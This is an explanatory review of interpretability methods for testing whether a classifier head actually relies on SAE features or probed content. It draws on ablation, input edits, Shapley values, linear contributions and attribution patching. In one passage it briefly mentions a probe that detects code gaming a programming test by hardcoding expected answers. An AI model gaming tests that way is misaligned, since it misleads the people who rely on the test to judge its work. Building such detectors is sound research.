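Researchers sometimes call a feature causally inert for reasons that have little to do with the head. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a toy network that compresses 32 known properties into 8 numbers and reconstructs them. The network represents 22 of the properties well. Bal trained SAEs on the 8 numbers and matched each property to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, then switched on one property at a time and ablated its matched feature. Bal calls a match causally inert if the SAE feature never fires while the property is present.

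In the original runs, 17 of the 22 nearest matches (77%) were inert in a deliberately poor SAE, compared with 2 of 22 in a good one. The 77% is a share of all the nearest matches, including bad ones, although the abstract describes it as a share of the features that met the usual standard of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. Only about 11% of the properties met that standard in the poor SAE, and Bal mentions just one of the 17 inert matches as having met it.

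Bal later made the training procedure deterministic and repeated the audit on newly trained SAEs. In the poor SAE, 18 matches met the standard and 3 of those were inert. On a Windows computer, 19 met the standard and 4 were inert, because tiny rounding differences pushed one borderline feature over the threshold. In the good SAE, all 22 matches met the standard and 2 were inert. Between 9% and 21% of the well-matched features were therefore inert, depending on the SAE and the computer.

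Some of the inert matches had a similarity above 0.999. Bal found that this happens because the toy network sometimes stores two properties in opposite directions along one line. Properties 1 and 8 are such a pair, and the SAE learnt a single feature for their line. An SAE feature can only have a positive activation, so this one fires for property 1 and never for property 8. It still counts as an almost perfect match for property 8 because the usual measure disregards the sign.

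Ablating the feature when property 8 is present does nothing, because its activation is already zero. Yet pushing the representation along the feature's direction with the correct sign strongly and specifically raises the network's output for property 8, so the later part of the network uses that direction even though the SAE fails to detect it. This is nearly the opposite of the PolarBERT case, in which the feature is active but doesn't affect the head's output. Reports of an ablation that has no effect should therefore also state how often the feature was active.

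Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, found features that activate with no apparent effect on the output. They trained small language models on artificial languages with known rules. In one language, each string is an arithmetic expression with the operators written first, so a model has to keep track of how many more expressions are needed to complete the string. One SAE feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

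If the model used this feature as a counter, fixing it at a high value should make the model stop after one more expression. The researchers fixed it at its largest observed size, at the corresponding negative value and at zero. In the four examples they give, the model needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions and produced exactly that many under every setting. In a simplified version of English, they varied a feature that fires only on adjectives. This hardly changed the mix of parts of speech in the output or the share of grammatical sentences.

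The models probably do use the count and the part of speech, because they produced valid strings more than 99% of the time, which would be very hard without this information. The SAE probably found directions that merely correlate with the information the models use, or only one of several copies of it.

A second experiment by Menon and colleagues supports this reading. They changed the SAE's training so that blending the features of two similar tokens had to blend the model's outputs in the same proportion. The new SAE also had an adjective feature, and changing it changed how likely the model was to predict a noun, the only part of speech that can follow an adjective in this language. The language model was the same throughout, so the earlier null result was due to the choice of features. The method worked only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, where the options for the next word don't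 depend on the rest of the sentence.

The PolarBERT paper partly answers this objection, because its dictionaries were also trained around the output and the bright-clean feature still didn't matter. There was also less reason to expect that feature to matter, since a model may be able to estimate a neutrino's direction without judging how clean the event is, but can hardly write valid expressions without counting.

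### Content can matter where a probe finds little

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in simple images, and it reached 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information about the whole image, and in the standard design the head reads only this token.

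The researchers took one image with two objects, A and B, and another with only A. They copied the token for A from the two-object image into the one-object image at a chosen layer, then ran the remaining layers. In the middle layers, the copy changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though A is present in both images. The token for A evidently carried some information about the total count, although linear probes recovered the count from such tokens rather poorly.

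The pattern reversed in the final layers, where probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy but copying those tokens no longer affected the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, the object tokens are still passing information to the CLS token. Editing the object tokens there therefore matters, and information that arrives later may overwrite whatever a researcher copies into the CLS token. By the final layers the transfer is complete, so the object tokens still contain the count but no longer affect the head. On this account, whether content is used depends on the token and layer examined, even within one network and for one head.

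The middle-layer result is a reason not to treat a probe's failure as evidence that a model doesn't use some content. Ravichander and colleagues had suggested that a negative probing result could be more meaningful than a positive one. But it is uncertain how strong this counterexample is. The dataset provides only 750 training images, while each token has 768 numbers, so a probe with more data might have found the count in the middle layers too. The copying experiments also cover just 20 pairs of images in a single model.

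### How common is the gap in large models?

None of these experiments estimates how often the heads of large deployed models ignore features that carry content. PolarBERT has eight layers, the language models that Menon and colleagues trained have two, and Bal's toy network has a bottleneck of 8 numbers. Researchers often choose such systems because they know the true properties of the inputs, which allows careful causal tests, but the results are weak evidence of what is typical in other models.

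Bal applied his audit to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model. He wrote prompts for 83 concepts and had to estimate each concept's direction from them, so he lowered the required similarity to 0.50. Seven concepts had a match at that threshold, and one of the seven matches never fired. Even if the seven were a random sample, one in seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to nearly 60%. The audit also measures how many SAE features fail to fire, not how many features a head ignores.

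To measure that share, researchers would need a defensible list of contentful features, a chosen head, a set of inputs and a minimum effect. The result would depend heavily on the list. In PolarBERT, most of the 1,024 features corresponded to none of the concepts tested, and only three in the final layer passed as readings of a concept. The direction head ignored all three, but three features are too few to estimate a rate for other models.

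The gap probably differs between kinds of model. A language model's own head has to predict the next token in every sort of text, so most of the content in the representation is probably useful to it at some point. A threat detector or a reward model often consists of a narrow head on a representation that a language model learnt for much broader purposes. This is more like PolarBERT's direction head, and the representation could carry more content that the head never uses.

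## What can be learnt from watching features and predictions together?

A researcher who cannot edit activations or read the head's weights can still record how strongly each feature fires on an input and what the head outputs, which a label of the feature's content does not include. The choice of inputs affects how much the researcher can learn about the head's reliance on a feature more than the number of inputs does.

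### Association with the output

In the invented threat detector, a simple association is badly misleading because the head ignores the weapon feature c, yet c matches the detector's decision in 90% of messages. Both are on half the time, so each has a variance of 0.25. They are on together in 45% of messages, compared with 25% if they were independent, so their covariance is 0.20 and their correlation is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. The AUROC is the probability that c is higher in a random flagged message than in a random unflagged one, with ties counted as half. The probability that c is on in the flagged message and off in the unflagged one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that c is the same in both is 0.18, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. Both the correlation and the AUROC are as high as one would hope to see for a feature that the head does rely on.

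A weak association is also poor evidence that a head ignores a feature. Suppose a different detector flags a message when exactly one of c and s is on. It flags 10% of messages that mention a weapon and 10% of those that don't. Its decisions therefore have no association with c, even though changing c while holding s fixed would reverse every decision.

Real classifiers also don't always depend on cues that predict the right answer well. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected ten surface cues associated with particular answers in the training data. One cue is "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high with this cue as without it, but neither model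 depended on it. BERT depended on the other nine cues and RoBERTa on only six of them. Both models learnt from the same data, so the associations in that data can't explain the difference.

How often a feature fires is also a poor guide to its causal importance. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.24 between the two across 20 SAEs. The correlation was negative in three of the four types of SAE, meaning that rarely active features were more likely to matter. The positive overall figure came from the fourth type, whose design ties how often a feature fires to how strongly it fires.

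### Matching and conflict cases

Matching removes the part of an association that a third variable explains. The detector flags 90% of messages that mention a weapon and 10% of the rest. But it flags every message in capitals and no others, so the gap of 80 percentage points disappears when the researcher compares messages with the same capitalisation. The PolarBERT researchers used matching in the same way to check the labels on their features.

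Matching controls only for the variables someone thinks to include. A researcher who matches messages on length and topic but not on capitals may still find the whole gap. Matching on everything is impossible, because just twenty yes-or-no variables divide the messages into more than a million groups, most of them empty.

Regression can adjust for many variables at once, but it assumes that their effects combine in some simple way. A linear regression of the detector's output on both features would give s a coefficient of 4 and c a coefficient of 0. These coefficients are correct, but only because the head is linear and some messages have one feature without the other.

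In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) use regression to predict the representation h from a set of labelled properties, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. They then leave out one property, refit this "encoding probe" and measure how much less of the variance in h it explains. In the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recover which speech sounds were present. But leaving the speech sounds out of the encoding probe made almost no difference there, so they accounted for very little of the representation.

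The encoding probe shows more clearly what shapes h, and it accounts for correlations between properties. But Shen and colleagues describe the method as observational and say it can't establish a property's role in the model's computations.

The threat detector's two features conflict in 10% of messages, and only those messages distinguish them. A sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 100 conflicts, and looking at those alone would show that the decision follows s.

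The other 900 messages are still useful for comparison. A head that computed 4s + c − 2.5 would flag the same messages as the real one, even though c affects all its scores. For messages in capitals, that head outputs 2.5 if they mention a weapon and 1.5 if they don't, while the real head outputs 2 in both cases. A researcher therefore needs the scores as well as the decisions, both for messages in which the features agree and for those in which they conflict.

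Conflict cases are also better evidence against one feature than for its rival. If messages in capitals that mention no weapon usually contain insults, the head might be responding to the insults. Ravuru and Srivastava take sentence pairs in which a cue suggests the wrong answer, and check whether the classifier gives that answer more often than it does without the cue. They treat this only as a screening step, because pairs with and without the cue may differ in other ways.

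Observation can sometimes show that a head ignores a feature, if the researcher records the output as well as the representation h and the inputs separate the relevant features. When the researcher measures only h, Bal is right to argue that going from a well-matched direction to a causal claim takes an intervention, not another measurement of h.

### Editing the input

When conflict cases are rare, researchers can write their own. Changing "BRING THE KNIFE" to "BRING THE BREAD" should turn c off and leave s on, and the detector's output stays at 2. Changing it to "bring the knife" turns s off and leaves c on, and the output falls to −2.

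Ravuru and Srivastava automated this process. A language model rewrote each example to remove a cue without changing the correct answer, a program confirmed that the cue was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct answer. The researchers counted a classifier as dependent on a cue if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated answer, by more than 3 percentage points on average. By this test, BERT depended on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six.

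They also tested 13 word cues in classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive, and none passed. They had expected this because the words express what the classifier should detect. But an edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive probably has to express the praise another way. If the prediction doesn't change, the classifier doesn't need that particular word, but it may still rely heavily on words of praise in general.

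A successful edit establishes that something it changed affects the output. It doesn't establish which feature is responsible, because changing the text usually changes several features at once. For a linear head, if an edit changes the activation of feature j by Δfⱼ and the reconstruction error by Δe, the output changes by

Σ Δfⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·Δe

The feature of interest contributes only one term to this sum. Suppose that deleting "I have a gun" turns off a weapon feature with a weight of 0 and an anger feature with a weight of 3. The output falls by 3, and someone who looks only at the text will attribute the change to the weapon. Recording all the features before and after the edit would expose this mistake but not always fix it, since there may be no natural way to edit the text so that it loses the gun and keeps the anger.

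Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* when they edited the grammatical gender of nouns in ordinary Spanish sentences. Changing "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) to the feminine "la programadora talentosa" changes the article and adjective as well as the noun. Some edits produce grammatical but very unlikely sentences, such as one in which a man gives birth to six babies.

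Unlikely sentences can be useful because they break associations that a probe could otherwise rely on. Probes that predicted gender from a whole-sentence representation were over 90% accurate on the original data. When the researchers added the edited sentences, accuracy fell to around 60%, which they describe as close to chance. Much of the earlier accuracy had evidently come from other properties that tend to accompany gender.

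Amini and colleagues prefer to edit inputs because researchers can rarely be sure that editing a representation changes only the intended property. That is a good reason for studying how a model responds to gender through input edits, but such edits have much the same weakness as a test of whether a head relies on one particular feature. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their edits can't hold every other property of the text fixed. They also removed cues together when several occurred in one example, so they treat the measured effect as an upper limit on what any single cue contributes.

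### Combinations that never occur

In most observational studies, the main worry is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. People who take a drug may already be healthier in ways that nobody measured. A head that reads only h has no hidden confounder in this sense. Its output is a fixed function of h, so nothing can affect the output except through numbers that the researcher can record. (Recording only the SAE's features would leave out the reconstruction error, which the head also reads.)

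The difficulty is that some combinations of features may never occur. Suppose that c and s had the same value in every message. The following heads would then be impossible to tell apart from their outputs:

| Head | Both on | Both off | Only c on | Only s on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s − 2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4c − 2 | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| 2c + 2s − 2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

One prediction head could ignore the weapons feature, another could ignore the capitals feature, and a third could use both equally. Their predictions would differ only when the two features conflict, which never happens in these messages. A million more messages like these would not help distinguish the heads, because each would repeat one of the two cases already seen. Even if the features conflict once in 10,000 messages, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no conflict.

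Statisticians call the missing condition positivity, which requires that each value of the variable under study have some chance of occurring alongside each setting of the others. Amini and colleagues restricted their study of gender to animate nouns for this reason. The Spanish word for bridge, "puente", is always masculine, so no sentence can show how a model would represent it as feminine. In a real representation with hundreds of numbers, data can cover only a tiny part of the possible combinations. The head would still produce some output for each combination missing from the data, and that output might first appear when the deployed model receives a new kind of input.

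Training may not lead a head to use the more reliable or more meaningful of two correlated features. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on data with an easy cue and a difficult one that takes more than one layer to compute. They measured reliance on each cue by testing the networks on data in which the other cue no longer predicted the answer. The networks relied more on the easy cue when it matched the answer 80% of the time, even though the difficult one matched it 90% of the time.

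Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on data in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. Probes of the trained networks recovered colour much better than shape, and shape better than texture. The order was the same before training, when the networks' weights were random. A developer can therefore roughly guess which of two redundant properties a network will favour, but the guess would be based on how other networks behaved.

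### Should an explanation be true to the model or true to the data?

Correlated features also cause a long-running disagreement about how to explain predictions. Many explanation methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players, which here are the features of one input. The calculation starts from the average output and fills in the features' actual values one at a time. Each feature's credit is the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, averaged over every possible order.

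Researchers disagree about how to calculate the expected output when only some values are known. The observational version averages over real inputs that share those values. The interventional version keeps the known values and draws the rest from the whole population, even if the resulting combination never occurs in reality. For a message that mentions a weapon and is in capitals, the two versions give:

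| | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Expected output, only c known | 1.6 | 0 |
| Expected output, only s known | 2 | 2 |
| Expected output, both known | 2 | 2 |
| Credit for c | 0.8 | 0 |
| Credit for s | 1.2 | 2 |

Because 90% of messages that mention a weapon are in capitals, the expected output for these messages is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Feature c contributes 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 0.8. The observational version thus gives 40% of the credit to a feature that the head never uses.

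Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard this as a mistake. In their simplest example, two inputs are always equal and the function uses only the first, but the observational version divides the credit equally between them. They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, however they are causally related in the outside world, so an explanation should describe what happens when somebody sets one input and leaves the others alone.

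Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational values also assigned importance to body mass index, which was not one of the model's inputs. That would mislead someone trying to understand how the model works, but it could help an auditor notice that a model depends indirectly on something its developers deliberately excluded, such as a protected characteristic.

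They illustrate the choice with two further cases. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's variables by their credit for the prediction and set the top ones to their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, so it would be more useful to an applicant who wants a different decision. The other case used a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. When the model was sparse and tended to pick one gene from each correlated group, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. This would suit a biologist, who cares more about finding all the genes that might matter than about which ones a particular model selected.

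*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. For reliance, though, truth to the model seems fairly clearly the better aim, because the question is about a particular head. Chen and colleagues also prefer it for most work that explains models.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. A head's output on a combination that could never arise may not matter. But a combination missing from a dataset may still be possible. For example, a person who wants to avoid the detector can easily write a threat in lower case. Interventional values can also be harder to estimate in practice, because they may require outputs that nobody has recorded, while records of ordinary inputs and outputs are enough to estimate the observational ones.

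### Training a new head on the contentful features

Developers can also train a new head on the contentful features alone. If it predicts nearly as well as the existing head, those features carry enough information for the task, but this doesn't show that the existing head uses them. In the threat detector, a new head could compute 4c − 2 from c alone and reproduce 90% of the existing head's decisions, even though the existing head doesn't use c.

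Spurious features may separate classes as well as task-relevant ones do. *FiLoRA* (2026) compares the distance between the average representations of different classes when only task-relevant features remain and when only spurious features remain. The difference was marginal, so a good result with the relevant features would be little evidence of which set a model had used.

A new head can also use information that the old one didn't. Ravuru and Srivastava froze the representation in a BERT classifier of toxic comments and retrained only the head, on data balanced so that cues such as mentions of certain groups no longer predicted toxicity. The classifier's accuracy on the worst-performing combination of answer and identity group rose from 59% to 72%. The representation hadn't changed, so it must already have contained information that the original head didn't use properly.

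A new head trained on the contentful features alone can be more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. If it can't come close to the existing head's accuracy, the existing head must be using something else in h, assuming the new head is flexible enough and has enough training data to make good use of those features.

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, combines several kinds of evidence about how a classifier predicts Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire worked with Prima Mente, whose model Pleiades represents fragments of DNA found in blood. The classifier uses these representations and was trained on data from 81 people. Goodfire concludes that patterns in fragment length dominate the classifier's decisions.

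Probes recovered fragment length and methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, but the researchers note that this doesn't show which one the classifier relies on. They then used gradients to identify nine SAE features that they say account for most of the classifier's performance. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The representations also formed a U-shaped curve as length varied, with distinctive points at some biologically significant lengths. The researchers also trained a separate logistic regression on 11 measures of fragment length, chosen from 2,478 candidates. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from another study.

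Of these results, only the gradients concern how the existing classifier responds to its input. The probes and the curve describe the representation. The logistic regression doesn't use the representation, and would have scored the same if the classifier had ignored fragment length. Goodfire doesn't describe any experiment that removes the nine features and reruns the classifier.

The regression does support the claim that fragment length is a promising marker of the disease. A similar model using only methylation scored 0.55, although with so few people the 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.56 to 0.95 for length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation). Goodfire presents the work mainly as a way to find hypotheses worth testing. For that purpose it may not matter much whether the classifier relies on fragment length, but it would matter to a doctor who wanted to know why the classifier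 had flagged a particular patient.

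## When do a head's weights and gradients settle the matter?

If a head is linear, researchers can use its weights and the feature activations to calculate exactly what removing a feature would do, so they don't need to run the ablation. If the head is non-linear, they can use gradients to estimate the effect, but the estimates range from almost perfect to badly wrong.

### The calculation for a linear head

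A linear head computes g(h) = w·h + k. Replacing h with the SAE's description of it, b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + e, gives

g(h) = (k + w·b) + Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·e

The part in brackets is the same for every input. Each feature contributes its activation fᵢ times w·dᵢ, the head's weight on the feature's direction, and the reconstruction error contributes w·e. Setting feature i to zero removes its term and leaves the others unchanged, so the output changes by exactly −fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

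Suppose a threat detector with a linear head flags any message that scores above zero, and one message produces these terms:

| Term | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a weapon | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Written in capitals | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Contains an insult | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Names a victim | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.3 |

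The score is 2.5, so the detector flags the message. Removing the capitals feature would lower the score to −0.5, and the message would pass. Removing the weapon feature would lower it only to 2.3. Removing the capitals and insult features together would lower the score by 4.0, the sum of their separate effects, because no term in a linear head depends on more than one feature.

Reading the weights can also distinguish heads that give identical outputs, such as 4s − 2 and 4c − 2 when the features s and c always have the same value.

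Some real classifiers have heads of this kind. The profession classifier that Marks and colleagues trained is a logistic regression on a language model's second-to-last-layer representation, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. Averaging is also linear, so the formula gives the exact effect of any feature in that layer on the classifier's score. It doesn't cover features in earlier layers, because the layers in between transform them non-linearly.

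### Activations, errors and dictionaries

The weights alone aren't enough to tell whether the head relies on a feature. In the table, the feature with the largest weight contributes nothing because it is inactive, but it would add 5 to the score of a message where its activation was 1.

The reconstruction error can also make a list of features misleading. Tiwari and colleagues found this in a linear probe of the language model Qwen3-8B. The probe detects code that passes a programming test by hardcoding the expected answers. Its average margin was 3.84, with 1.00 from the SAE's features and constant and 2.84, or 74%, from the reconstruction error. Removing the 50 features that best reproduced the probe's output changed 32.7% of its decisions when it received only the SAE's reconstruction, but 2.1% when it received the full representation.

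The formula still gives the right effect for each feature in such a case. But even if none of the features matters much, the head may still use the content, because the content may lie in the reconstruction error e. This can happen even when the error is small overall. If h has a length of 10 and e has a length of 2, the squared length of e is only 4% of that of h, but a head whose weights point along e could get most of its output from it. The quantity to report is w·e, which takes one more multiplication to compute.

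*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes a check that also works when later stages are non-linear. Makelov, Lange and Nanda replace the representation with the SAE's reconstruction, which drops the error, and measure how much of the model's performance on a task remains. They then keep the error and replace the reconstruction with its average, to see whether the model can still do the task without the reconstruction.

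A feature's contribution also depends on the dictionary. Let h = (1, 1) and w = (4, 0), so that the output is 4. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with an activation of 1, and their contributions are 4 and 0. Another has (1, 0) with an activation of 0.25 and (0.6, 0.8) with an activation of 1.25, and their contributions are 1 and 3. Both dictionaries reproduce h exactly. Their second features have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and might well receive the same label, even though their shares of the output are zero and three quarters.

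SAEs can split a representation in ways that affect this calculation. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on a task in which GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". For a concept with only two values, the SAEs tended to learn many small features without a clear meaning. When two concepts were relevant, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if it was only slightly larger.

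Splitting a feature can make it look unimportant. If one feature contributes 1.0 and a larger dictionary replaces it with two that contribute 0.5 each, neither passes a threshold of 0.6. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* reports a possible case in the language model Gemma-2-2B. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to about a million features, the number above a fixed importance threshold rose from 328 to 1,427, but it dipped when the dictionary had 65,536 features. The paper suggests that splitting caused the dip, though its test was indirect. A claim about a particular feature is much safer if the feature has a similar contribution in several separately trained dictionaries.

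### Normalisation and competing classes

Many language models have a normalisation layer just before the final weights. This layer divides the representation by a measure of its size, so each feature's effect on the output depends on all the others.

Suppose h is made up of two features in perpendicular directions, with sizes 3 and 4, so its length is 5. The head divides h by its length, then applies a weight of 10 to the first feature and 0 to the second. The output is 10 × 3/5 = 6. Removing the second feature shortens h to 3 and raises the output to 10 × 3/3 = 10, a change of 4, even though that feature's weight is zero.

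Researchers sometimes keep the divisor fixed at its original value, which makes the linear formula exact again. The formula then gives the feature's contribution to the score at the current scale. It doesn't predict the effect of removing the feature from the running model, because the model would recalculate the divisor.

A head with several classes has a weight vector for each class, and the feature's effect on a decision depends on the differences between these vectors. A feature that adds 3 to every class's score doesn't change which class scores highest, even though its weights are large. For two classes, the relevant weight is (w₁ − w₂)·dᵢ.

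With more than two classes, checking only the top two can miss a feature's effect on the prediction. Suppose classes A, B and C score 5, 4 and 3.5, and a feature contributes 2 to A, 2 to B and nothing to C. The feature doesn't affect the gap between A and B, but without it the scores are 3, 2 and 3.5, so the head predicts C instead of A.

Converting scores to probabilities adds another non-linearity. In a two-class logistic regression, subtracting 3 from a score of 2.5 lowers the probability from 92% to 38%, while subtracting 3 from a score of 8 lowers it from 99.97% to 99.3%. Because the contributions are exact for the score, researchers should add them up before converting it to a probability.

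### A large weight does not establish a feature's content

Weights can settle whether a linear head relies on a feature, but they don't show what the feature represents. Suppose a head has to recover a signal from two features:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The best weights are 1 and −1, since x₁ − x₂ equals the signal. Although x₂ has no information about the signal, the head relies heavily on it, and removing it would let all the noise through to the output. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, because it cancels an unwanted part of another variable. If x₁ contained twice as much noise, the best weights would be 1 and −2, and x₂ would have the larger weight in magnitude.

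Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues discuss this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Neuroscientists often train linear classifiers on recordings of brain activity to learn where in the brain a process takes place. In their example, a large weight on a location that records only noise could dangerously mislead a surgeon deciding which tissue to remove.

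Their usual remedy converts the weights into a pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity with the formula

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

Here W contains the weights, Σₓ is the covariance of the inputs, and Σₛ is the covariance of the quantity that the classifier recovers. If the signal and the noise above are independent and each has variance 1, then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The pattern is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for x₁ and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for x₂.

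The pattern correctly shows that only x₁ carries the signal. But each entry is the covariance between a feature and the head's output, divided by the variance of the signal. It measures association, and it gives 0 for a feature whose removal would badly damage the output. Researchers can use the pattern to learn what a feature represents, but they need the weights to tell whether a linear head relies on it.

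The distinction could easily matter for a threat detector. Suppose its "anger" feature also responds to exclamation marks, and the head corrects for this by giving a large negative weight to a feature for exclamation marks. An inspector who saw that weight might conclude that the detector classifies messages by their punctuation. The head does rely on punctuation, but it uses it to measure anger more accurately.

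Evidence from a head's weights also applies only to that head. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes for truth with different penalties on large weights, and all of them were at least 98% accurate on the training data. But when the researchers compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each penalised probe with the top 30 in the unpenalised probe, between 7% and 62% of the features on either list were on both.

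### Gradients as local weights

In a non-linear head, the effective weight on a feature can vary between inputs. The gradient ∂g/∂fᵢ is the slope of the output as the activation of feature i changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. It equals ∇g(h)·dᵢ, where ∇g(h) is the vector of slopes with respect to each number in h, so computing ∇g(h) once gives the slope for every feature in the dictionary. For a linear head, the slope is always w·dᵢ.

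Multiplying the slope by the size of an edit gives an estimate of its effect. If f′ᵢ is the replacement value, then

g(h) − g(h′) ≈ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ) ∂g/∂fᵢ

When the replacement is zero, this estimate is the gradient times the activation. When the replacement comes from another input, the method is called attribution patching. Activation patching computes the effect exactly by inserting the other input's value and rerunning the rest of the model.

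The main advantage of attribution patching is speed. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Measuring the effect of each one exactly would require a separate run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass, the step that calculates gradients.

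The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole edit. Consider a head that levels off:

g(f) = 1 − max(0, 1 − f)

The output rises with f until f reaches 1, then stays at 1. At f = 2 the gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is 0. But removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0. A detector whose score levels off once the evidence is strong would have its smallest gradients on the messages it flags most confidently.

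The estimate can also be too large. Suppose f starts at 0, where the slope is 1, and a researcher raises it to 2. The estimated change is 2, but the real change is 1.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the original value and its replacement. Marks and colleagues use ten points. For the head above, with f = 2 and a replacement of 0, these are 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1.8. The slope is 1 at the five points below 1 and 0 at the other five, counting the corner at f = 1 as flat. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the change of 2 gives the correct effect, 1.

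If only one feature changes along the path, integrated gradients converge on the exact ablation effect as the number of points grows. But researchers often change many features together to save time, and the result can then differ from any single-feature ablation. Suppose the output is f₁ + f₂, capped at 1, and both features are at 1. Removing either one changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients along a path that lowers both features together assign 0.5 to each. This is a reasonable way to divide the joint effect, but it doesn't correctly predict the effect of removing one feature.

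### How close are the estimates to real effects?

Marks and colleagues compared attribution patching and integrated gradients with exact effects for SAE features and errors on 30 sentences. Attribution patching was accurate for most parts of the small language model they studied, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients were considerably more accurate.

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is the levelling-off just described, which often occurs in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. When one token already receives nearly all the attention, small changes have almost no effect, but replacing the relevant activation may redirect the attention entirely. Recalculating the attention exactly and using gradients only for later steps removes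 most of this error.

The other reason is that effects can cancel. A component may affect the output directly and also, in the opposite direction, through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is +1. An estimate that gets the direct effect right but puts the indirect effect at −9.9 has an error of only 10% on the indirect effect, but its total is +0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the calculation with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then averaging the absolute values of the results.

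Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, provide more systematic evidence on the size of the errors. They expand the true effect of an edit δ as

true effect = gradient·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the representation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so for small edits its error grows roughly with the square of the edit's size.

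In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the median error was 4–7% for attention heads and 42–45% for the whole representation at one position in the text. For individual neurons, it was 33–35% when the researchers edited the input to the activation function and 4–6% when they edited the output.

A method with a moderate typical error can still be seriously wrong about particular components. On the sentence-completion task with names, one attention head in GPT-2 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. Adding the second term of the expansion raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

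Estimates for SAE features were much more accurate. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 on the same task, and the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.9999 in one layer and 0.9996 in the other. This is probably because replacing a single feature changes the representation only slightly. However, a few features with large effects can dominate a correlation, so the estimates for some of the others could still have large relative errors.

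The result may also depend on the type of edit. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* scored features by gradient times activation. Across 1,000 features of Gemma-2-2B, the scores correlated at 0.838 with the effects of activation patching. They correlated at only 0.36 with the effects of setting features to zero. The correlation with the effects of setting features to their average was 0.19, too weak to distinguish from no correlation. Gradient times activation is meant to approximate the effect of setting a feature to zero, so the 0.36 correlation is a reason not to treat the score as a substitute for that test.

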